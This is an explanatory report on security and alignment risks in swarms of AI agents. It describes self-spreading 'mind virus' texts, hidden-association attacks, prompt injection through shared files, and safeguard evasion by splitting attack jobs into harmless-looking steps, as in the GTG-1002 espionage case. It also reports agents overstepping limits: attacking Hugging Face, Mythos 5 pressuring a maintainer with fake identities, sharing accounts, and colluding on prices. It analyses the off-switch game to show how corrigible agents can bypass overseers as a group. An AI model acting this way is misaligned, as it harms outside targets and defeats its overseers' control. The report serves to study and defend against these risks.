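A text promoting the dominance of AI over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread more easily. In one run, Haiku agents that were supposed to be programming became absorbed in whale welfare and wrote code for translating whale calls.

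In the most harmful behaviour, Gemini agents probed the cloud server they were running on, but this happened in only 1 of 20 trials with the AI dominance text. More often, they edited startup files so that the message would persist. All the ideas spread less well when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest.

A separate experiment tested whether a text could survive a long chain of brief meetings. An infected agent exchanged messages with a new one, and the harness then erased the conversation, so the text could survive only in the new agent's files. Each newly infected agent then met another new one, for up to ten steps. Many ideas changed along the way. For example, a text about American dominance turned into a concern for the type of computer system the agents ran on. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word lasted better.

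The researchers also made four texts that told agents to do something specific, from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting files in a user's home directory. All four spread with both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at a rate that depended on where the infected agent had saved the text.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | New agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | New agent did not take it up |
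|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, saved there by the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The harness loaded the file of standing instructions into the system prompt at the start of each session. Agents that had saved the text elsewhere often overlooked or dismissed it, and never mentioned it to anyone. The comparison is imperfect because agents chose where to save the text, and the more reluctant ones may have avoided putting it in their standing instructions. The result is still a good reason not to let agents rewrite their own system prompts.

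Newer or larger models were not always safer. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these texts even when the researchers put them in its instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents spread the texts less when they had a task to do, mostly because the task distracted them.

The most effective measure was a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading patterns of thought. When the researchers added it to agents' standing instructions, the spread stopped. The warning still worked against new texts developed specifically to defeat it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text that had infected them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and Anderson says their result shows that it is easy to mitigate at present.

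This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the texts openly asked agents to copy them, and the warning told agents to look out for such requests. Anderson suggests that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really spread in a swarm.

Other research gives a reason not to rely on instructions alone. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents played repeated three-player games that set self-interest against the common good. The agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour through the interaction itself, and repeating their system prompts often made this worse. General reminders may therefore fail against a gradual change in behaviour, even if a specific warning works against a recognisable attack.

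### Spread through hidden associations

A warning is harder to write when the dangerous message looks harmless. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent could pass on a preference without mentioning it. The method relied on odd associations inside language models. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. For each of ten animals, the researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit combinations and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

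The researchers then put six agents in a line. They told the first to love one of the numbers and to share that love with the second, which wrote to the third, and so on. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded the conversations in which an agent had named the animal, which were under 1% of the total.

Talking about any number could change the answers, so random numbers are the fairest comparison. On average, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often after the lion numbers as after random numbers. By the sixth agent, the effect had shrunk to about twice as often. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Experiments with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave broadly similar results.

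Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for an effect on honesty, using TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. This time they used three Qwen agents and compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. The third agent answered 74.2% of the questions correctly after the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after the "deceitful" ones. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so the distraction of discussing numbers lowered the score about ten times as much as the hidden bias did.

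The attack is still worth studying because a filter that looks for hostile instructions would not flag the messages. However, the associations are specific to each model, so a number that influences one model may have no effect on another in the same swarm. The experiments measured preferences and test answers, and do not show that a hidden association could make an agent follow a particular order, such as sending out a password.

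### When a spreading text dies out

Gu and colleagues used an infection model similar to the earlier one for errors, but theirs follows the affected share of the group over time. Let *I* be the share of agents affected, *b* the rate at which the text spreads and *g* the rate at which agents recover. Then

*dI*/*dt* = *bI*(1 − *I*) − *gI*.

The left side is the rate at which the affected share changes. The term *bI*(1 − *I*) is the rate of new cases, each of which requires an affected agent to meet an unaffected one. The term *gI* is the rate at which agents recover, for instance because the text drops out of their memory.

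At the beginning almost every agent is unaffected, so the share grows at a rate of about *b* − *g*. Growth slows as affected agents increasingly meet each other, and it stops when *b*(1 − *I*) equals *g*. The share then stays at

*I* = 1 − *g*/*b*.

With *b* at 0.6 and *g* at 0.2, the share settles at two thirds. If *g* is at least as large as *b*, the text dies out. (In *Agent Smith*, only one agent in each pair could infect the other, which limits *b* to 0.5, so 0.6 describes a group with more contact.)

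Starting from 1% of agents, a text with these rates reaches a third of the group after about 10 rounds and 60% after about 16. Agents recover and then catch the text again, so the affected agents change over time, which makes cleanup difficult. If the company resets nearly all of its agents but misses 1%, the text will be back at 60% about 16 rounds later. Papadopoulos and colleagues also warn that most infected agents must be reset at once or the text will return.

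Changing the rates has a more lasting effect. If a warning halves *b* to 0.3, the share settles at one third, and if it lowers *b* to 0.2, the text disappears. Papadopoulos and colleagues offer a similar rule of thumb. If a text infects a new agent with probability *p* at each meeting, it tends to spread when an infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. That is about two meetings for a text in an agent's standing instructions, where *p* is 55%, and about six for a text in another file, where *p* is 17%.

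### Why a shared board is different

The equation assumes that agents meet in pairs. On a board that everyone reads, one post can reach the whole group at once, so new cases no longer depend on how many agents are already affected. The post also remains after its author has recovered or finished its run. If *a* is the rate at which unaffected agents read and adopt the post, the equation becomes

*dI*/*dt* = *a*(1 − *I*) − *gI*,

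and the affected share settles at *a*/(*a* + *g*). With *a* at 0.05 and *g* at 0.2, that is 20%. Spreading from pair to pair, a text with *b* at 0.05 would have died out, because agents would recover faster than they infected each other. On the board it never dies out while the post is there, so cleaning the agents without cleaning the board achieves little.

Agents on a board can also see how many others support an idea. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes an attack in which planted agents push a group past a tipping point and then leave. The remaining agents reinforce each other's new position, so deleting the original posts might not reverse the shift. The pairwise equation has no tipping point because it gives every meeting the same chance of infection, regardless of what the rest of the group believes.

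Anderson extends the concern to any environment that many agents share, such as a code repository used throughout an AI company. One misleading file there could affect all the agents at about the same time, even if they never messaged each other.

A busy board can also protect agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that their texts failed to spread there. The agents were more suspicious, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The texts spread moderately on Gemini 3 Flash only after the researchers added a conventional computer virus that overwrote agents' standing instructions. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempted mind viruses, but none was very successful. A swarm's internal board probably offers less protection because its members expect posts to be relevant to their work, as they did on the OpenAI agents'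 board in July.

### What each defence leaves exposed

A source label records where a piece of text came from. In the payment example, the rule in the shared file would be labeled "from a customer complaint", which would give the database agent a reason to doubt it. The weaker spread under the social network description suggests that models take such information into account. But a label is only more text for the model to weigh, and it can disappear in a summary, so the harness should attach it automatically. It is also hard to label a report based on ten sources, one of them untrusted. Labeling the whole report untrusted is cautious, but after a few rounds of summaries nearly everything in the swarm would have that label, and it would no longer help agents decide what to trust.

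Message authentication, like the signatures that some of OpenAI's agents used in July, prevents impersonation if the harness checks every message before delivering it. The signature should also cover the time and the intended recipient, or an attacker could resend yesterday's genuine order to restart the database. Authentication doesn't protect against messages from a genuine member that has been influenced by a hostile text. Every infected agent in the *Mind Viruses* experiments was a genuine member of its group, so its signature would have been valid. Signatures also identify an agent only if no other agent has its secret key. Agents do share accounts. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Mythos 5 using GitHub accounts created by other agents.

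A stronger measure is to separate the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. Mostafavi's survey includes a version in which one model inspects and another executes. For the payment service, the reading agent's only tool could be a form with fields for a transaction number, a date and an error code. The acting agent would see only the completed form, which has no room for a fake procedure. But the details could still be false, and an attacker might get the wrong transaction refunded. The method also suits open-ended work poorly, because a swarm investigating unexplained failures needs descriptions that don't fit fields chosen in advance, and adding a comments box means hostile text can get through again.

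Memory that expires raises the recovery rate *g*. In one set of Gu and colleagues' tests, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78% to 54%. Cutting it to six instead raised the share to 88%, apparently because the hostile image had fewer ordinary ones to compete with. Expiry also fails if agents renew the text before it disappears. The harness in the chain experiment erased every conversation, but the texts survived because agents had copied them into files. With expiry, the company would also lose useful information, such as the discovery that the logs use UTC.

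Rolling memory back to an earlier version is more selective, but someone has to know when the attack began, because a version saved after that would restore the hostile text. The rollback has to cover all the shared files and affected agents at once, or remaining copies of the text can reinfect the others. It also cannot undo what agents have already done outside the swarm, such as paying the attacker a refund.

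These defences fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that four defences built into its six-agent system lowered the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. That is a large improvement, but small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they do with cheating. A company that accepts complaints from the public cannot easily limit an attacker to one attempt, and 50 independent attempts at 4.2% each would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

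## Harm from steps that look harmless one by one

Filters, source labels and signatures help a swarm recognise messages it should not trust. They help much less when no single message or action is suspicious. Two agents can together leak a password while each stays within its permissions, and a dozen can carry out a break-in by each doing a routine piece of the work.

### How permissions combine

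Suppose the payment company's database agent can read the database password but has no network access. A second agent looks up software documentation online and cannot open the database. Both arrangements are sensible, since one agent cannot send the password out and the other doesn't have it. But both agents can read and write the swarm's shared file. If an arrow means that information can move from one place to the next, the result is this graph:

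password → database agent → shared file → documentation agent → outside website

The database agent's permissions supply the first two arrows and the documentation agent's supply the last two, so the password can reach the outside only through both agents. This could happen without anyone intending harm. The database agent might report an error by pasting its settings, including the password, into the shared file, and the documentation agent might then post that report on a public help forum.

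A group's reach is everything its members can obtain by combining their permissions and discoveries. Calculating it means starting with what the members have, adding whatever that makes possible, and repeating until nothing new appears.

| Round | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Start | The four permissions in the graph |
| 1 | A copy of the password in the shared file |
| 2 | A copy in the documentation agent's context |
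| 3 | The password on an outside website |

The database agent alone would stop after round 1, and the documentation agent alone would never get the password. Removing any one of the four arrows prevents the leak.

Discoveries extend what agents can reach without any change in permissions. Suppose the documentation agent learns that the database accepts logins from the internet. Anyone who finds the leaked password can now read the customer records. This step requires both the password and the open connection, and Spera represents such steps with rules that have several preconditions. Spera's argument that an ordinary graph cannot express the danger of combining safe agents holds when the graph's arrows are fixed and the agents differ only in where they start. In the password example, the agents add the arrows themselves, so an ordinary path through the graph is enough to show the danger.

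Adding an agent to a group never reduces what the group can reach, so if the whole group cannot reach anything forbidden, no smaller group within it can either. A developer with 45 agents can therefore do one calculation for the full group instead of checking all 990 pairs and 14,190 trios. But the calculation needs a complete list of permissions and rules, and agents on an open-ended task keep discovering new ones. It also includes every possible outcome, however unlikely, and almost any swarm with a secret, a network connection and a shared file is unsafe by this standard. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding where to put a check than for estimating the risk.

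Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step requiring several capabilities together. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure shows that such combinations are common but doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

### A harmful job in acceptable pieces

Splitting work among the agents in a swarm also splits up the knowledge of what the work is for. Models are trained to refuse requests that they recognise as harmful, but a subagent with a narrow brief may have no way to recognise the harm. For example, a company that suspects a leak might check which logins on a list still work, and a thief would do the same with stolen logins. The difference is who owns the logins, and the subagent's brief may not include that.

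Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who divided their work into steps that looked harmless one by one. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

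The attackers built a system in which Claude, acting as an orchestrator, split each attack into technical tasks and gave them to Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also falsely told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test a client's defences.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
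| Exploring | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Prepared, tested and carried out the attack | Approved the move from exploring to attacking |
| Going further | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of stolen logins |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
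| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one of Anthropic's two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results. People's share of the working time in these examples was therefore between about 1% and 14%.

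That small share included the decisions to attack, to use stolen logins and to take data out, so people remained in control of the highly automated campaign. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, decided on their own to attack Hugging Face.

Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity, which fits how the attackers had divided the work. A long series of tasks can form a suspicious pattern even when each task looks acceptable.

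### Which claims outsiders questioned

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would cooperate so well with attackers when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. The article also questioned the value of so much automation when so few of the attacks succeeded.

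Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC, in *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not explained how it linked the group to China, and the Chinese embassy in the United States denied any involvement. Anthropic also corrected the shorter post that accompanied its report. The post had described thousands of requests per second at the peak, but there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

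Beaumont's point is fair, and Anthropic itself reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. But their use of those tools isn't evidence against the claim that they avoided Claude's refusals by dividing the job. The low success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how a team of human hackers would have done against the same targets.

Tentler's objection is more serious. Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% figure from the pace, number and pattern of requests, and outsiders cannot check it without the records. Dividing the work may explain why Claude refused so little, since the attackers did not openly ask for an attack. It doesn't explain how they coped with Claude's nonsense, which Anthropic concedes was a problem for them.

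Later evidence makes the general method more credible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one extortion case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

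As Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, this newer report includes technical traces that security teams can use to look for the same attackers. These traces partly address Zugec's complaint for the later cases, but they cannot confirm the 2025 figures. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such operations are.

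Blocking whole categories of dangerous requests would make it harder to hide an attack in small pieces. Anderson points out that this doesn't prevent harmful work outside those categories, and that openly downloadable models are highly vulnerable because they depend on refusals. Telling every subagent the purpose of the job helps only if the stated purpose is true, and GTG-1002 supplied a false one. Examining the tasks together is more promising, and requires monitoring the whole group of agents as well as each agent.

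### How numbers make a rare discovery likely

Agents working on a harmless task can also come across something dangerous. If 1,000 agents work independently and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to switch off the payment company's fraud checks, the chance that at least one agent finds a way is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Tests of a single agent would probably miss this danger. A developer would have under a 10% chance of seeing the shortcut even once in 100 test runs, and would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

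If the agents cannot communicate, on average one of the thousand finds the shortcut. A shared board makes any discovery available to all of them, which raises the average number that could use it to about 630.

Sharing matters even more when an attack needs two discoveries. Suppose each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making each discovery. Any one agent then has a one-in-a-million chance of making both, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 isolated agents does is about 0.1%. If the agents share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries. Each discovery has a 63% chance of being made by at least one agent, so the group has both with a probability of 0.63², or about 40%. Sharing makes the attack about 400 times as likely to become possible, even though the agents are no more capable or malicious.

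These figures assume that each agent's chance is independent of the others', which is doubtful for copies of one model. For example, the shortcut might be visible in only one task out of ten, where each agent has a 1% chance of finding it. The average chance per agent is still 0.1%. But if all 1,000 agents work on the same task, the chance that any of them finds the shortcut is only about 10%, because it usually isn't visible. When it is visible, about ten agents find it. Similar agents can therefore make a discovery less likely overall but harder to contain, since stopping the first agent leaves several others that have also found the shortcut.

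The attack on Hugging Face involved this kind of combination: some agents found logins and others used them to go further. Anthropic's bug-hunting experiment, however, showed little sign that communication helped once both groups searched the same code. Anderson suggests that coordination matters more in real attacks because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of weakness to look for. Both results fit the idea that sharing helps much more when an attack combines several discoveries than when a flaw lies in one piece of code, where a single agent can find it.

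### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get an agent that has it to act on its behalf. Security researchers call the second agent a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without the privilege induces to misuse its authority. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) credits the first description to Hardy and notes that a similar problem can arise when an agent summarises untrusted text for a more privileged one, as the support agent did with the false rule in the complaint.

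The same can happen without any hidden instruction. Suppose a stranger demands $5,000 from a support agent that cannot issue refunds. The support agent forwards the demand to the refund agent as "Please refund $5,000 to this customer." The refund agent assumes that someone has checked the claim, and pays. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of failure as an authorized agent being used in a way that was not intended.

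*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this failure depends on the receiving agent treating a request as already approved. It also describes a variant in which an agent without a permission creates another agent that has it. For example, if the support agent can create subagents and every subagent has a refund tool, the support agent can issue refunds through a subagent.

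The rule that delegation cannot expand an agent's privileges prevents this variant. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the rule to a task's purpose, the data and operations involved, where the data may go, and how many times agents may delegate further. But the rule would not have stopped the refund agent from paying the stranger, because that agent already had permission from the company and needed no authority from the support agent. *DelegateGuard* therefore also tracks who holds each permission and how they obtained it. Agents with narrow permissions can still cause harm together. The database agent and the documentation agent each had less access than a single agent doing both jobs would have, but together they could still leak the password.

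### Who approved the refund?

Suppose the company investigates the $5,000 payment. The payment system recorded a valid login by the refund agent. The refund agent's record traces the payment to the support agent, which was following the orchestrator's instruction to resolve complaints. The orchestrator was acting for the head of payments, who had asked it to clear the backlog. The authority for the payment therefore came from the head of payments, even though paying $5,000 was a stranger's idea.

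Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend keeping two records, one of how authority passed from person to agent to tool and one of the information that led to the action. The first record alone would show an unbroken chain from the head of payments to the refund. A system that also checked the second could detect that the only reason for the refund was an unverified complaint.

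Long chains make this harder because each agent may know only who sent it the last message. In a decentralised group, the chain also branches and merges. For example, one agent might suggest compensating a customer, a second might propose an amount, and a third might supply the account number. A refund agent might then combine their messages into a payment that none of them requested.

*Delegation Without Trust* calls for cryptographic records that trace the authority at every step back to a person. A test in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* gives some support for checking authority separately from the agents' own judgement. In a system of four agents, a compromised reviewing agent could bypass genuine review, but a separate check still blocked unauthorised actions by requiring a signed permission valid for one task and one use. The comparison with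 and without this check used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence of the method's reliability.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person challenge it afterwards. They also list limiting the combined effect of separate actions as a major unsolved problem. Without such limits, a swarm could have valid approval for every step and still leak the password.

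Even a complete record can't show whether a step was authorized if the original approval was vague, as many are when goals are open-ended. The head of payments asked the swarm to clear the backlog but didn't say whether it could issue a $5,000 refund. A signature would prove who gave that instruction, but not whether it covered the refund.

The approval may also no longer be valid when an agent acts on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents can keep running after their supervisor has stopped, and that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work. If the refund agent checks its authority only at 9 a.m. and the head of payments withdraws it at noon, the agent can go on paying customers all afternoon.

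## Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

The head of payments can withdraw permission for refunds, but the order works only if the agents obey it. A developer can test whether a single agent accepts such orders and waits for approval before a risky step, but the result may not hold for a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still bypass the person in charge when they work side by side.

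### Why a single agent waits

The proof extends *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a mathematical model of one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Let *u* be the value of the action, which is negative if the action does harm. The person knows *u*, but the agent can only estimate it, so waiting lets the person block a harmful action.

People also make mistakes. In the model, the person approves the action with probability

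1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/*β*)),

where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *β* at 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and wrongly blocks it otherwise. Suppose the agent's estimate of *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is willing to wait only if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

An agent gains more from the person's knowledge than it loses through the person's mistakes only when it is unsure. A confident agent therefore acts, or switches itself off if it expects the action to do harm.

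### Two advertising campaigns

In the paper's main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign despite the manager's kill switch, ask the manager whether to launch it, or scrap it permanently. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. With *β* also at 1, an agent waits if its estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so each agent is corrigible on its own. Each cell in the table gives agent 1's expected value first and agent 2's second.

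| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to ask (0.49 against 0.48). If agent 2 launches, asking becomes risky for agent 1, because the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. So agent 1 launches too (−0.10 against −0.18), and agent 2 reasons the same way.

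A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait. Here the only equilibrium is for both agents to launch. By the agents' own estimates, both would do better if both asked, but agent 1 would then gain slightly by launching instead (0.41 for launching, 0.39 for asking).

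These agents are only just corrigible alone, but the result doesn't depend on that. By the paper's formula, a double launch remains an equilibrium for less confident agents as long as each values its own campaign above 0.3, well within the limit of 0.5, and the other's equally far below zero. For some of these values, asking is also an equilibrium, so the group might behave well but isn't guaranteed to.

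Corrigibility does carry over to the group when the combined value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values. Whatever agent 2 does then changes the value of all of agent 1's options by the same amount, so agent 1's preference stays the same. Even a small departure from this condition can break the result. If two campaigns together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 will ask when alone but launch when it expects the other to launch. The values of changes to a shared computer system seldom add up this way, as the cache and the memory cut showed.

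### What the proof leaves out

The agents in the model choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other. Their beliefs are fixed, and each knows what the other believes. Real agents can ask each other what they intend to do, and Agrawal and colleagues note that this could make matters better or worse.

How much talking helps depends on why the agents fail to wait. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Each prefers to wait if the other waits and to act if the other acts, so a believable promise to wait would solve the problem. Such a promise would not solve the problem in the advertising example, because agent 1 wants to launch even when it is certain that agent 2 will ask.

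The result also depends on human error, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the agents believed that the manager always chose correctly. More reliable approval would therefore weaken the incentive to bypass it, but only for agents that weigh their options roughly as they do in the model. Language models may not, and we can't infer from the proof how often a real swarm would fail this way.

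### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from language models. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups, all running on Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, in scenarios based on cases where US agencies had taken action against companies. In these, the group worked as a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other. The other two were software projects.

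Groups did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they fitted Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. After Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the difference was still 2.27 points.

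A language model did the scoring, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for groups. The model's scores were 0.85 and 0.42, so the human ratings showed a somewhat smaller gap in the same direction.

The run records suggest how the groups came to neglect ethics. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Other agents often ignored the emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. An agent that refused to take part also lost its influence, because the willing agents carried on without it.

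Review did not reliably help. One software task was to recommend news articles, and false stories attracted more views. In one run, an agent found a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap was much smaller on two of the three tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups' ethics deficit fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the other software task, deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It stayed at 0.14 on news recommendations. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. The study is good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members, but because all the models date from 2025, it is a poor guide to how often this happens with today's models.

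### Four explanations for shared misconduct

Many of the agents in the consultancy never considered the ethical problem. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face generally knew they were exceeding their scope, so narrow assignments cannot fully explain that attack.

Agents may use the conduct of other agents to justify their own. Some of OpenAI's agents gave this as their reason for continuing, but it could have been an excuse for something they would have done anyway.

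Training may also teach agents to defer to each other. OpenAI believes that training its models as subagents had this effect. Only about a quarter of the attacking agents whose reasons investigators recorded mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so direct obedience was probably not the main cause of the attacks. Deference could still have made agents more willing to accept a peer's suggestion.

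Every copy may also have the same fault and show it in the same situation. If so, an impossible task pushes each agent towards cheating separately, with very little influence from the others.

Finally, agents that are already inclined to cheat may find one another. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to discover the message board unless they were already looking for ways around their tasks. The agents on the board were therefore not a representative sample, and they might have been easy to persuade because the messages supported what they were already doing.

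The July records are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI tested never joined the board, but many of them had tasks they could solve honestly, so they make a poor comparison group. Researchers could run a better experiment by restoring many copies of one agent to the moment just before it finds the board and changing one condition at a time.

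| Explanation | What the researchers change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' conduct is a justification | Whether the board shows peers breaking the rules or refusing to | Agents follow whichever example they see |
| Training teaches deference | Whether the model had subagent training | The same messages influence the trained model more |
| The situation triggers a shared fault | Whether the agent can communicate at all | Isolated copies misbehave about as often |
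| Agents inclined to cheat find one another | Whether agents find the board themselves or join at random | Agents placed there at random misbehave much less |

More than one explanation could be true. An agent already inclined to cheat might look for the board, then go further because of what it reads there. The explanation matters because removing the board would achieve little if isolated copies behave just as badly. Anderson adds that the behaviour would be less worrying if it came mostly from subagent training than if models had learned secret cooperation as a generally useful strategy.

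### Mythos 5 in the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned coordination in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 attempts that seven models made at a hacking challenge in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable rates, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, and some later agents built on what others had left behind.

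In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The apparent supporters were all the same agent, so group behavior isn't needed to explain this part of the incident.

One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos agent deliberately exposed the login details so that other agents could use the accounts. But Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, reports that Sol broke into an account that another agent had created.

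Some of the behaviour appeared without any contact between agents. iTnews reports that four Mythos runs independently used public services to open their attack tools to the internet, and that Sol did the same. This fits the idea that the same situation triggers the same fault, even in models from different companies.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. This mistake only partly explains why agents overstepped those limits, because they also did so in others where they had everything they needed.

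A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea of a shared fault. AISI put the model into simulated versions of the original test. The model often attacked again, and it often decided on poor grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The original agent's conduct was therefore not a one-off. But a fault shared by every copy doesn't explain why an agent would publish its login details for strangers. AISI also warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions.

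### The same choice at the same moment

In Anthropic's experiments, copies of a model behaved alike even when nothing had gone wrong. Agents chose the same name for their code and flooded the same job queue. In a writing workshop, agents repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

In another experiment, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

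Similarity among agents can also remove competition. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this market, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price approaches their cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

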